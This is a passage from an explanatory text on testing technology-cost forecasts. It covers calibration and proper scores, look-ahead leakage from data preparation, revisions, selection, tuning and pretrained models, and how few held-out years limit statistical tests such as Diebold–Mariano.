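The last column of the table uses the whole forecast distribution instead of one range. It gives the probability the forecaster assigned to values at or below the actual one, which statisticians call the probability integral transform. If the distributions are right, these numbers should spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many forecasts. Clustering at both ends means the distributions are too narrow, clustering in the middle means they are too wide, and clustering at one end means the forecasts are biased.

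Here five of the six values lie below 0.2 or above 0.8, where one would expect two or three. This was hard to see from the 95 per cent ranges alone, but ranges meant to hold half the outcomes would have held only one of the six. Lafond and colleagues applied the same check to hindcasts for 51 technologies and found the results broadly compatible with their model.

### Proper scores

A proper score combines a forecast's accuracy and width in one number. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* explains that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe.

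One widely used example is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\right)^2 dx$$

$F(x)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $x$, and the second term jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual value $y$. The score therefore measures the gap between the forecast distribution and one that puts all its weight on the actual value, so a lower score is better. For a forecast of a single value, the score equals the absolute error, so researchers can use it to compare forecasts with and without ranges.

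The drift forecast for year 10 was −0.675, and the actual value was −0.75. Three forecasters could put normal distributions of different widths around that forecast.

| Standard deviation | 95% range | Inside? | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.71 to −0.64 | No | 0.064 | 4.0 |
| 0.08 | −0.83 to −0.52 | Yes | 0.045 | −1.2 |
| 0.30 | −1.26 to −0.09 | Yes | 0.078 | −0.3 |

The second and third forecasters have the same coverage, even though the third's range runs from 28 to 92 per cent of the year 1 cost. Their CRPS values differ, and the third's is slightly worse than the 0.075 that a single-value forecast of −0.675 would score.

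The last column gives another proper score, the negative logarithm of the probability density at the actual value. The overconfident first forecaster does by far the worst on this score. *Proper Scoring Rules*, an introduction to forecast evaluation in energy markets, notes that the penalty can become arbitrarily large when a forecaster assigns almost no probability to an outcome that then occurs. This helps expose overconfidence, but it also means one bad miss can decide a comparison. With either score, a researcher should average over many forecasts, because luck partly determines which width scores best on a single outcome.

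### Why ranges from training residuals are too narrow

A quick way to make a range is to assume that future errors will be about as large as the training data's distances from the fitted curve. In the invented series, a straight line through the logs of years 1 to 6 leaves residuals with a standard deviation of 0.009. Two standard deviations either side give a range of ±0.019. All six later values fall outside it, and the largest miss, 0.207 in year 9, is eleven times the half-width.

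Residuals are small by design, because fitting chooses the line closest to the data points. They also leave out error in the estimated slope, whose effect on the forecast grows with the horizon. Lafond and colleagues remark that studies of experience curves seldom acknowledge this uncertainty. If shocks persist, as in a random walk, they accumulate over the years ahead, but a range based on residuals has the same width at every horizon. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies that found such ranges too narrow.

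Forecast ranges can be too narrow even when the formula behind them allows for accumulating shocks and an uncertain drift. When Farmer and Lafond assumed that each year's shock was independent of the last, their formula predicted squared errors about half as large as those in their hindcasts. If errors were normally distributed, a nominal 95 per cent range based on that assumption would cover only about 83 per cent of outcomes.

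## Keeping later knowledge out of the test

A test with a suitable error measure and a fair baseline can still mislead if the method had information from after the forecast origin. Splitting the record by date prevents only the most obvious form of this look-ahead, fitting a model directly to the test years. Later knowledge can also enter when the researcher prepares the data or picks the technologies before the split, or adjusts the method after it.

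### Preparing the data with the whole record

Researchers often smooth, rescale or fill gaps in a series before they divide it. If they use the whole record to do this, the early values partly depend on later ones. A centred three-year average, for example, replaces each value with the mean of that year and the years on either side. In the invented cost series, this changes year 9 from −0.60 to −0.627, because the average includes year 10's value of −0.75. A drift forecast for year 10 then misses the actual cost by 0.049 instead of 0.075. Over the six origins, the root mean squared one-year error falls from 0.064 to 0.055.

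A forecaster at the time could have averaged only the latest three years. That average lags behind a falling cost, and using it raises the error to 0.130. So smoothing makes this method look better in the test, though it would have made actual forecasts much less accurate.

Dividing a series by its highest value can cause a similar problem. If an early patent count becomes 0.05 after scaling, the count will later reach twenty times that level, and a neural network trained on many series scaled this way could learn to predict the growth. The drift method is unaffected, because dividing every cost by the same number does not alter the yearly changes in log cost.

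Taking an S-curve's ceiling from the full record is probably the most damaging use of later knowledge. The forecast then relies on the level the technology eventually reached, which early data could hardly have revealed. A ceiling is legitimate if someone could have justified it at the forecast origin, such as 100 per cent of households.

Later knowledge can enter even careful studies in subtler ways. Wright's law needs cumulative production since a technology began, but most records start later. Lafond and colleagues estimated the missing production by dividing output in the first recorded year by the average growth rate of output over the whole record. If first-year output was 100 units and output grew by 10 per cent a year over the full record, this gives 1,000 earlier units. A forecaster at an early origin who had seen growth of 20 per cent up to then would have estimated 500. In economics,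 *MACROCAST* (2026), a study of a pretrained forecasting model, starts its evaluation in 1999 but takes its rules for transforming and excluding series from a 2016 paper, which had derived them from the full revised sample.

To detect this sort of look-ahead, a researcher can delete the test years and prepare the data again. If any training value or constant changes, later data had influenced it. The researcher can fix this by repeating the preparation separately at each origin. In *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, Ahmed (2026) proposes calculating scales only from data available at the time and filling gaps forwards, using only earlier values.

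### Records that change after the origin

Even a series that researchers haven't altered may differ from the one a forecaster would have seen at the time, because agencies later correct their figures and patent offices publish applications some time after they are filed. Statisticians use the term "vintage" for the version of a record that existed on a given date.

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, measured how much the choice of data vintage can matter. They examined an AI system, built by Aygün and colleagues, that forecast COVID-19 hospitalisations in 52 US states and territories up to three weeks ahead. In a retrospective test on the 2024/25 season, its mean weighted interval score, which is lower when forecast ranges are narrow and accurate, was 25.9. This was 11 per cent better than the benchmark's 29.1. The benchmark combined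 forecasts that research teams had submitted to a US government platform at the time. But those teams had worked with each week's provisional data, while the AI system used the corrected figures.

Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the last data point before each forecast later changed:

| Later revision of the last data point | AI system's score divided by the benchmark's |
|---|---|
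| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

The system had no advantage where the data hardly changed. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20 per cent of the total difference. Bracher and Funk conclude that revisions explain almost all of the gain. A reworked version of the system later competed in real time during the 2025/26 season and came first for all three diseases it covered, so the method may well be good even though the first test could not show it.

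Rebuilding the data as they stood at each forecast origin keeps later revisions out of the test. For US economic statistics, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps an archive of past versions called ALFRED. Cost data rarely have a similar archive, but old editions of a yearbook or market report can serve instead.

Patent counts change more after the fact than most indicators. Applications typically stay unpublished for 18 months after filing, so at the end of 2010 a count by filing year would have missed nearly everything filed since the middle of 2009. *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies* (2023) warns that incomplete years produce an artificial decline, and it leaves the latest year out of its trends. A hindcast from 2010 that uses today's counts gives the forecaster about a year and a half of filings that nobody outside the patent offices could have counted then.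 The newest test years are also still incomplete, so even a correct forecast will look too high.

Citations take longer still to accumulate. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) identifies AI patents in four ways. With one of them, the average wait before a citation fell from 13.7 years for patents of the 1990s to 4.3 years for those of the 2010s. The data end in 2019, so recent patents could not have long waits, and the fall is not reliable evidence of faster uptake. *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026) needs five years of later citations for each patent, so it stops its sample at 2015.

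If the date alone predicts an outcome too well, the test may be flawed. Yousef, Ye and Cheng (2026), in *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals*, grouped 201,710 new pairings of patent codes by how later inventions reused them over the following 20 years, then tried to predict each pairing's group from data on its first year. Seven early features scored 0.914 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the calendar year alone scored 0.874. Pairings from 2020 had little time to be reused before the data ended in 2022, so the year might have predicted the groups only because it showed which reuse records were cut short. Yousef and colleagues therefore repeated the test on pairings with ten full years of data. They concluded that the year was predictive mainly because of real changes in what people patented.

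Patent offices also move old patents between classes. Lafond and Kim (2017), in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, found that 40 per cent of US patents granted in 1976 are now in a different main class. The number of classes grew by about two and a half a year, but rebuilding that history from today's classes makes it look as if most classes appeared in the nineteenth century and few afterwards.

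A patent series based on today's classes contains hindsight because examiners create new classes partly in response to fields that have grown. Lafond and Kim also found that reclassified patents receive more citations than others, so the changes are not random and do not cancel out. A researcher can avoid this problem by using the class assigned at grant. If a class did not yet exist at the forecast origin, a forecaster could not have used it to track the technology.

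The researcher must also decide which version of the actual value to score against. Ahmed simulated data and used a simple model to forecast both the first published value and the value in force 180 days later. Giving the model later revisions of its past data reduced the mean absolute error for the 180-day value from 0.75 to 0.67, a difference that could be chance. For the first published value, it raised the error from 0.98 to 1.17, more than chance would explain, so look-ahead can make a method look worse than it is. The first published values shared errors that persisted from month to month, and the revisions had removed the evidence of those errors from the past data.

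### Choosing technologies that succeeded

A researcher assembling a data set knows which technologies were still improving in 2000, which a forecaster in 1975 did not. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept those whose costs had fallen significantly over the full record. They used a one-sided test at the 10 per cent level, which nobody could have run at an early origin because it uses the later data. The test removed 13 technologies, including crude oil, refined cane sugar, onshore gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen.

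The filter matters less than one might expect if each technology improves at a constant average rate. With a window of $m$ yearly changes and a horizon of $\tau$ years, the error of a drift forecast is

$$\mathcal{E} = \sum_{\text{future}} n_i - \frac{\tau}{m}\sum_{\text{past}} n_i$$

where the $n_i$ are yearly shocks with variance $K^2$. A run of bad shocks anywhere in the record makes a technology more likely to fail the test. But if the shocks are independent, the covariance between the forecast error and the sum of all the shocks is $\tau K^2 - (\tau/m)\,mK^2 = 0$. Selecting technologies by their average change then does not favour small errors. (The significance test also divides by volatility, so it does favour steady series.)

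The filter becomes a more serious problem if rates of improvement change. Suppose a technology's log cost falls by 0.05 a year for ten years and then rises by 0.05 a year for ten more. A forecaster at the halfway point would extend the fall and, ten years later, find the cost 2.7 times as high as forecast. The average change over the full record is zero, so the filter drops the technology and its large forecast error. The filter is most likely to drop technologies whose progress stopped or reversed, which makes trend extrapolation look more reliable than it was.

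The size of this bias is unknown, and excluding these series could even have raised the average raw error. Some had low volatility, such as magnesium at 0.04 a year, and dropping such easy cases raises the average. Others, such as nuclear electricity at 0.22, were much more volatile.

Farmer and Lafond checked whether their results depended on the choice of technologies. In each of 10,000 trials, they kept a random 26 of the 53 technologies, and errors grew with the forecast horizon in much the same way. But every trial drew from technologies that had already passed the filter, so the check cannot show how the 13 excluded technologies would have affected the results. A better test would apply the filter separately at each origin, using only data up to that point, and keep every technology that passed, whatever happened to it later.

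Lafond and colleagues started from the same 53 technologies, so the filter also applies to their data. They removed DNA sequencing because it lacked production data, and electric ranges because production had not grown during the recorded period. They also warn that the underlying database, which came from published experience curves, is probably strongly biased. Researchers presumably publish them more often for products whose costs fell.

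### Tuning on the test years

Choosing a setting because it gives low errors on the test years lets information from those years into the forecast, as does choosing a cut after the fact. In the invented series, a researcher who compares "no change" with drift at all six origins will choose drift and report its one-year error of 0.064. A researcher who compares them only on origins 6 to 8 will choose "no change", which has an error of 0.147 on origins 9 to 11. The second procedure tests what a forecaster would have had to do, including choosing the method.

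Researchers can also tune the forecast ranges and leave the central forecasts alone. Farmer and Lafond allowed for correlation between successive shocks through a parameter $\theta$. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gave 0.25, but they adopted 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match those in the hindcast. At long horizons the expected squared error is proportional to

$$\frac{(1+\theta)^2}{1+\theta^2}$$

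which is 1.47 for the lower value and 1.90 for the higher one, so the choice widens the ranges by about 14 per cent. Farmer and Lafond point out that this is one parameter fitted to more than 6,000 forecasts. Those forecasts overlap heavily and come from only 53 technologies, however, and the agreement in overall error size is no longer an independent result. How errors grow over 20 horizons is still a real test, because one parameter could not have been adjusted to fit each horizon separately.

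Lafond and colleagues avoided this by averaging the correlations estimated from individual technologies, which gave 0.19. They noted that matching the forecast errors would have suggested a value near 0.4. Their average still uses the full records, so it includes later data, but they did not choose it to improve the test results.

Readers of a study will find tuning hard to detect. The usual clue is a setting that has no stated reason or differs from the same researchers' earlier work. To avoid the problem, researchers can choose all settings using early forecast origins, fix them, and score only the forecasts from later origins. If the records are too short for that, they can choose the settings on other, unrelated technologies, as with window lengths.

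### Supplying the future of another variable

Some methods forecast one quantity from another, as Wright's law forecasts cost from cumulative production. A hindcast is conditional if the researcher looks up the later production figures and uses them to forecast cost. In an unconditional test, the researcher must forecast production too, using only what was known at the forecast origin. The fighter jet study by Inman and colleagues was conditional because it took the specifications of later aircraft as given.

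Lafond and colleagues ran a conditional test of Wright's law on 51 products and technologies, among them chemicals, electronics, energy technologies, beer and milk. Writing $x_t$ for the log of cumulative production, they related yearly changes in log cost to yearly changes in $x_t$:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = -b\,(x_t - x_{t-1}) + \eta_t$$

At each origin they estimated $b$ by least squares from the latest five changes, then forecast

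$$\hat{y}_{t+\tau} = y_t - \hat{b}\,(x_{t+\tau} - x_t)$$

using the actual value of $x_{t+\tau}$. They repeated this for every origin that the records allowed, generally for horizons up to 20 years. For comparison, they made forecasts from the same years with the random walk with drift, which needs no production data. To combine steady and volatile technologies, they divided the errors of both methods by the same estimate of yearly volatility.

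The two methods' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, and Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. It did best at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. By contrast, an earlier study by Alberth (2008) forecast cost after given numbers of doublings in production and found the experience curve far better than a time trend.

The two methods nearly tie because cumulative production grows very smoothly. A single year's output is small compared with everything made before, so a boom or slump hardly changes the total. For primary aluminium, the standard deviation of the growth rate was 0.26 for yearly production but only 0.04 for cumulative production. If growth were perfectly steady, the two methods would give the same forecasts, and knowing future production would not improve them.

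The expected squared error shows when the two would differ:

$$E[\mathcal{E}^2] = \sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\cdot\frac{r_f^2}{s_p^2 + r_p^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, $r_p$ and $r_f$ are the average past and future growth of log cumulative production, and $s_p$ is the standard deviation of its past growth. With steady growth the fraction equals 1, which gives the formula for the drift method. Uneven past growth reduces the error because it lets the regression separate the effect of production from the passage of time. If production growth doubles after the origin, the fraction quadruples, since any mistake in $\hat{b}$ applies to twice as much growth.

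A conditional test is the right one when someone controls production. A government considering subsidies for a technology wants to know how much cheaper the technology would become if production doubled. It can choose the volume, so it does not need to forecast it, but it does need production to cause the fall in cost. Low forecast errors cannot establish that. Causation may run the other way, because a lower price attracts buyers and so raises production. The later production figures would then contain information about the cost that the method is supposed to forecast. Lafond and colleagues set this possibility aside to study the simplest model.

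When the question is what a technology will cost in a given year, the conditional test flatters Wright's law. The forecaster's actual error is

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{unconditional}} = \mathcal{E}_{\text{conditional}} - \hat{b}\,(x_{t+\tau} - \hat{x}_{t+\tau})$$

where $\hat{x}_{t+\tau}$ is the forecast of log cumulative production. Take solar modules, for which Lafond and colleagues estimate a $b$ of 0.38 and growth of about 0.32 a year in log cumulative production. A forecaster who expected growth of only 0.20 would be 1.2 too low after ten years. Even if Wright's law held perfectly, modules would be 37 per cent cheaper than forecast. The mistake is a plausible one, since most of the solar forecasts that Lafond and colleagues cite assumed that deployment would slow down.

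Their own forecast for solar modules assumed that production would keep growing at its past rate, with no uncertainty. It predicted a yearly fall in log cost of 0.1209, against 0.1213 from the drift method. They recommend the drift method for forecasts that assume business as usual, because it is simpler and almost as accurate. Wright's law had only a small advantage even with perfect knowledge of production, and that advantage might well disappear in an unconditional test. A researcher can check by scoring the method twice, once with actual production and once with production forecast from the same origin. The difference between the scores shows how much accuracy the method loses when future production is unknown.

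### Models that have already seen the test years

A pretrained model's training data affects every forecast it makes. If someone asks a language model trained in 2025 to forecast solar prices for 2020 as if it were 2015, its training data may already include the 2020 prices. Limiting the prompt to information available in 2015 does not help, because the later information is in the model's parameters.

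The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading language models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, a pattern that auditors take for leakage. The models' training data was legitimately more informative about the months just after the cutoff than about later ones. Zhang and Stadie also prove that no amount of data on forecasts and outcomes alone can distinguish leakage from this advantage.

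Partial memory of an outcome is enough to distort a score. Suppose a forecaster with no memory of the outcome would give an event a probability of 0.4, and the event happens. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 0.7, the squared error falls by three quarters, from 0.36 to 0.09. In general, moving a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the outcome removes a share $w(2-w)$ of the squared error. The absolute reduction is largest for outcomes that would have surprised a forecaster without that memory. In a technology test, those might be the sudden price collapses and stalled projects that best distinguish a good forecaster from a poor one.

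Zhang and Stadie measured leakage by training two copies of a language model, knowing which one had seen the answers. Both copies trained on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions and the other's had those outcomes removed. The copies scored about the same on questions with no planted documents. One planted document about a question lowered the mean squared error by about 0.01, 16 lowered it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063.

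Measuring leakage in a model whose training data are secret requires an outside reference. One option is to look for a sudden change in error at the cutoff, since accuracy without leakage should decline gradually, but this measures leakage only near that date. Another is to compare the model with a second one that could not have seen the outcomes but whose accuracy, leakage aside, changes over time in the same way. A poorly matched control can produce false alarms. One model appeared contaminated when compared with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, but not when compared with a better-matched control. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant jump in error for four leading models at their own cutoffs when they used other companies' models as controls, though these tests could have missed small effects. They did find a significant jump for GPT-5.5 in a closer comparison with archived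 real-time forecasts from the same model family.

Look-ahead does not always help models that forecast from numbers. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two families of time-series models, Chronos and TimesFM, whose developers had trained a separate version on financial data up to the end of each year. The researchers could therefore give versions with different training cutoffs the same past returns and ask them for the same forecast. The forecasts covered stock-market returns in the United States and 13 other countries, one to twelve months ahead.

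For the US market, they compared the vintage whose training data ended just before the forecast year with the next three vintages. The later vintages had trained on US returns from after the forecast origin, yet their squared errors were larger in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. The median difference was 5.9 per cent of the squared error of a historical-average forecast. Ordinary updating cannot explain this, because adding the last year before the origin reduced the error by 0.7 percentage points on the same scale, while adding the next year raised it by 5.7.

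A short calculation explains how knowing more can hurt. If a forecast has error $e$ and a later vintage changes the forecast by $D$, the squared error falls by

$$e^2 - (e - D)^2 = 2eD - D^2$$

Changing a forecast makes it more accurate only if the change is in the right direction and less than twice the original error. The later vintages changed the forecasts a good deal, but too few of the changes made them more accurate. Relationships learned from one market period may not hold in an earlier one.

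This result should not reassure technology forecasters much, because stock returns are very hard to predict, whereas the cost of solar modules followed a steep trend that a model could easily memorize. The direction of the effect also depended on the training data. When the models were trained on companies worldwide, the later vintages had slightly smaller errors for the US market, by a median of 1.4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues stress that a forecast from a model trained on future data is invalid as a historical test even when it scores worse.

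The cleanest fix is to use a model whose training data ends before the forecast origin. If no such model exists, the test years should come after the model's training cutoff, which leaves a very short test period for annual indicators. Ahmed adds that a list of training data sets can't rule out overlap, because it rarely shows which individual series the model was trained on.

### An audit list

1. Replace every value after the origin with an absurd number and rerun the forecast. It should not change. Ahmed includes an automatic test of this kind, and it catches faulty smoothing, scaling and filling as well as future inputs.
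2. Beside each input, record the date on which it became available as well as the date it describes.
3. Write down the rule for including technologies, and check that a forecaster could have applied it at the first origin.
4. For every setting, note which years and technologies determined its value.
5. If the method needs the future of another variable, report the score with actual values and with forecast ones.
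6. For a pretrained model, record the exact version and its training cutoff, and report separately any test years that fall after the cutoff.

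## How much a few held-out years can show

A test can pass every check on that list and still prove little, because a short record contains few new outcomes. All 21 errors in the rolling-origin test of the invented cost series come from only six new years. The fall in cost between years 9 and 10 affects 15 of those errors. Twelve come from forecasts that had to predict the fall, and three come from later forecasts that used it to estimate the drift.

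### Why the errors depend on each other

Forecasts from neighbouring origins have overlapping horizons. A five-year forecast made in year 6 covers years 7 to 11, and one made in year 7 covers years 8 to 12. Four of the five yearly shocks are the same, so a run of bad years spoils both forecasts. If the shocks are independent and the forecaster knows the true drift, the correlation between two neighbouring errors at horizon $h$ is

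$$\frac{h-1}{h}$$

which is 0.8 for five-year forecasts, 0.67 for three-year forecasts and zero for one-year forecasts.

Forecast errors are also correlated because the forecasts use overlapping training data. This matters most in a single-split test, where every forecast uses the same estimate of the drift. When the drift is estimated from five yearly changes, the errors two and three years ahead have a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.82 if the forecaster knew the drift.

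Refitting at each origin reduces this second kind of dependence. A shock that one forecast missed enters the next estimate of the drift and moves it in the direction of the shock. For the drift method with an expanding window and independent shocks, this exactly offsets the effect of the shared training data at a one-year horizon, so the one-year errors are uncorrelated. For the five-year forecasts from years 6 and 7, refitting lowers the correlation between the errors slightly, from 0.80 to 0.77.

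Real shocks may not be independent. In the invented series, which has clusters of slow and fast years, neighbouring one-year errors have a correlation of about 0.6. This estimate is very rough because it uses only five pairs.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent errors that would determine an average as precisely as the correlated ones do. If neighbouring errors have correlation $\rho$, those two origins apart have correlation $\rho^2$, and so on, then $n$ errors count as roughly

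$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, six errors count as two independent ones under the formula, which is an approximation for long series. An exact calculation gives 2.6. Both figures apply to measuring bias, the average error. Squared errors are less strongly correlated than the errors themselves, so the same six count as about 3.6 for measuring the mean squared error, if the errors are normally distributed.

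With overlapping horizons, by contrast, the correlation between errors falls to zero once their origins are $h$ years apart, so $n$ errors count as roughly $n/h$ independent ones. A thirty-year record with a minimum training length of five yearly changes yields 20 forecasts five years ahead, but these provide about as much information about bias as four independent forecasts would.

Six errors give only a rough estimate of a method's accuracy, even if they are independent. In the invented series, the drift method's one-year forecasts had a root mean squared error of 0.064. If the six errors were independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the method's true error would run from 0.041 to 0.142. That interval includes 0.108, the error for "no change" on the same years.

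### When every point falls inside the range

Suppose a forecaster publishes 95 per cent ranges and all four held-out values fall inside them. If the ranges are right and the outcomes are independent, this happens $0.95^4$, or 81 per cent, of the time. If the ranges actually cover only 80 per cent of outcomes, it still happens 41 per cent of the time. The result is about twice as likely in the first case as in the second, so it is only weak evidence that the ranges are right.

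| True coverage of the ranges | Chance of 4 out of 4 inside | 8 out of 8 | 14 out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 49% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 23% |
| 80% | 41% | 17% | 4% |

A researcher needs 14 independent outcomes without a miss to reject 80 per cent coverage at the usual 5 per cent level. Even ranges with exactly the promised 95 per cent coverage would miss at least once in about half of such tests. In the invented series, one of the six one-year forecasts missed. Ranges with exactly 95 per cent coverage would miss at least once in six tries 26 per cent of the time, so the miss is weak evidence that the ranges were too narrow.

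The evidence is weaker still because the years are not independent. In a single-split test, a value that stays inside its range one year is likely to do so the next. In the extreme case, where the four outcomes either all fall inside their ranges or all fall outside, full coverage would happen 95 per cent of the time with good ranges and 80 per cent of the time with poor ones, so it would hardly distinguish them.

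In *Generating Technology Evolution Prediction Intervals With Bootstrap Method* and a later extension, Zhang, Allaire and colleagues estimate forecast ranges by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data many times to see how much the results vary. Their method allows for uncertainty in both the parameters and the data, and it suits technology records because the observations need not be evenly spaced in time.

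Tsai and colleagues report tests of the method on the number of transistors in computer processors and on the performance of passenger aircraft. The processor model used data from 1970 to 2014 and the test ran to 2018, while the aircraft model used data from 1960 to 2004 and the test ran to 2008. In both tests, every held-out point fell inside its forecast range.

Each test covers only about four years, so the results cannot show with much certainty whether the forecast ranges are good or moderately too narrow. New products can add data points without adding many independent outcomes. For example, processors released in the same year often rely on similar manufacturing technology, so a delay in that technology would affect many of them at once.

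Coverage also can't be checked against a fixed 95 per cent level, because Zhang and colleagues chose the confidence level through a hold-out analysis instead of setting it in advance. This is a reasonable way to correct ranges that would otherwise be too narrow, but it means they had already tuned the method on held-out data. If they used the same years both to choose the level and to score the ranges, full coverage would be no surprise.

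### When one method wins every comparison

Counting wins has the same problem. A method that is no better than its rival has an even chance of winning each comparison, so it has a one in sixteen chance of winning four out of four independent comparisons. If a researcher tries five such methods, each on separate data, the chance that at least one wins all four is 28 per cent.

One year ahead in the invented series, drift has a smaller error than "no change" at four of the six origins. If the two methods were equally good, drift would win at least four times 34 per cent of the time. All four wins come from the last four origins, so a researcher who had started the test at year 8 could have reported four wins out of four. Equally good methods would produce that result one time in sixteen, but this figure would be meaningless if the researcher chose the starting year after seeing the results.

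### The Diebold–Mariano test

Counting wins ignores their size. The standard test that takes size into account comes from Diebold and Mariano (1994), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*. The researcher chooses a penalty for errors, such as the squared error, and calculates the difference in penalty between the two methods for each forecast:

$$d_t = e_{1t}^2 - e_{2t}^2$$

If the methods are equally accurate, these differences average zero in the long run. The test divides their observed average $\bar{d}$ by an estimate of its standard error:

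$$DM = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\bar{d}}{\hat{\omega}}, \qquad \hat{\omega}^2 = \hat{\gamma}_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat{\gamma}_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasts at horizon $h$, $\hat{\gamma}_0$ is the variance of the differences, and $\hat{\gamma}_j$ is the covariance between differences from origins $j$ years apart. The sum stops at $h-1$ because an optimal method's errors share no shocks when their origins are $h$ or more years apart. In a large sample, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

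With few forecasts, this procedure finds differences that are not there too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, describe the usual correction, which Harvey and others had proposed in 1997. It replaces $\sqrt{n}$ with a smaller factor,

$$\sqrt{n + 1 - 2h + \frac{h(h-1)}{n}}$$

and takes the threshold from Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which demands a larger value when $n$ is small.

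The correction makes a great difference when the invented series is used to compare drift with "no change". Positive values favour drift.

| | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 6 | 4 |
| Original statistic | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| Original 5% threshold | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Corrected statistic | 1.61 | 0.81 |
| Corrected 5% threshold | 2.57 | 3.18 |

Three years ahead, drift is significantly better under the original test, based on four overlapping forecasts, but the corrected statistic is far from its threshold. One year ahead, the difference is not significant under either version, even though the mean squared error of "no change" is 2.8 times that of drift. Even the corrected one-year statistic overstates the evidence for drift, because the formula for $h = 1$ leaves out all the covariances and neighbouring differences in this series are clearly correlated.

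At longer horizons, the variance estimate can break down. For the four-year horizon, the invented series has only three forecasts, and the terms in $\hat{\omega}^2$ always cancel to zero. In other small samples the estimate can be negative, which makes the test impossible to calculate. When Harvey and colleagues simulated forecasts six periods ahead, the estimate was negative about 20 per cent of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40 per cent of the time with eight. The problem also matters in practice, since they list several economic studies that used fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six periods or more.

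Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which in effect declares the difference significant. In the simulations, this raised the false-positive rate of a nominal 10 per cent test to almost 50 per cent. Treating such cases as not significant kept the rate at or below about 16 per cent, but made real differences harder to detect. A newer test by Coroneo and Iacone, whose variance estimate cannot be negative, had a false-positive rate that mostly stayed close to 10 per cent. Harvey and colleagues recommend this test for forecasts more than one period ahead and the corrected Diebold–Mariano test for forecasts one period ahead.

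A test with the right false-positive rate can still miss real differences. Harvey and colleagues had to make the difference between the two methods much larger in small samples to give their tests roughly comparable power at every sample size. They gave the worse method twice the error variance of the better one with 64 forecasts, seven times with 16, and twelve times with eight. Differences that large are rare between two sensible ways of extending a trend.

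A statistically insignificant difference in error is not evidence that two methods are equally good. A forecaster who has to choose between them can still reasonably pick the one with the lower error, though a few more held-out years might reverse the ranking.

### How long the test period needs to be

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, worked out how large an improvement must be for a test period of a given length to establish it. He simulated pairs of error series from two equally accurate methods and recorded how far apart their variances were by chance. The figures below are ratios of the worse method's error variance to the better one's. Chance alone would produce a larger ratio only 5 per cent of the time. The figures assume normally distributed errors with a mean of zero, so the ratio of variances is also the ratio of mean squared errors.

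| Number of test errors | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two methods' errors are unrelated | 3.18 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| Correlation of 0.9 between the methods | 1.69 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.5 from one period to the next | 1.84 | 1.52 | 1.35 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.9 from one period to the next | 2.31 | 2.04 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.40 |

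With ten test errors and unrelated methods, the worse method needs more than three times the mean squared error of the better one. In other words, the better method must cut the squared error by 69 per cent. (Ashley describes a ratio of 1.45 as a 45 per cent reduction, but measured from the worse method's error it is 31 per cent.)

Correlation between the methods' errors helps, because two methods that extend the same trend will usually miss the same surprises, and those shared errors largely cancel in a comparison. With a correlation of 0.9, a reduction of 41 per cent is enough with ten errors, and 21 per cent with forty. Correlation from one period to the next has the opposite effect, because it reduces the number of independent outcomes.

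The assumption of normal errors matters less when the two methods' errors are strongly correlated. Under a distribution with more extreme values, the threshold for ten errors rises from 3.18 to 4.50 if the two sets of errors are unrelated, but barely changes if their correlation is 0.9.

Ashley concludes that test periods much shorter than 40 observations are unlikely to be adequate, and that establishing a 20 per cent reduction typically takes more than 100. In an earlier working paper, *A New Technique for Postsample Model Selection and Validation* (1997), Ashley resampled the errors from a study of advertising and consumer spending and found that the 5 to 20 periods researchers usually held out were too few for a reduction of 20 to 30 per cent to be significant.

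In one of the 2003 paper's examples, a model of quarterly American stock prices had a mean squared error 16 per cent below that of a "no change" forecast over 96 quarters. The Diebold–Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.06, so 24 years of data were not quite enough to make the difference statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

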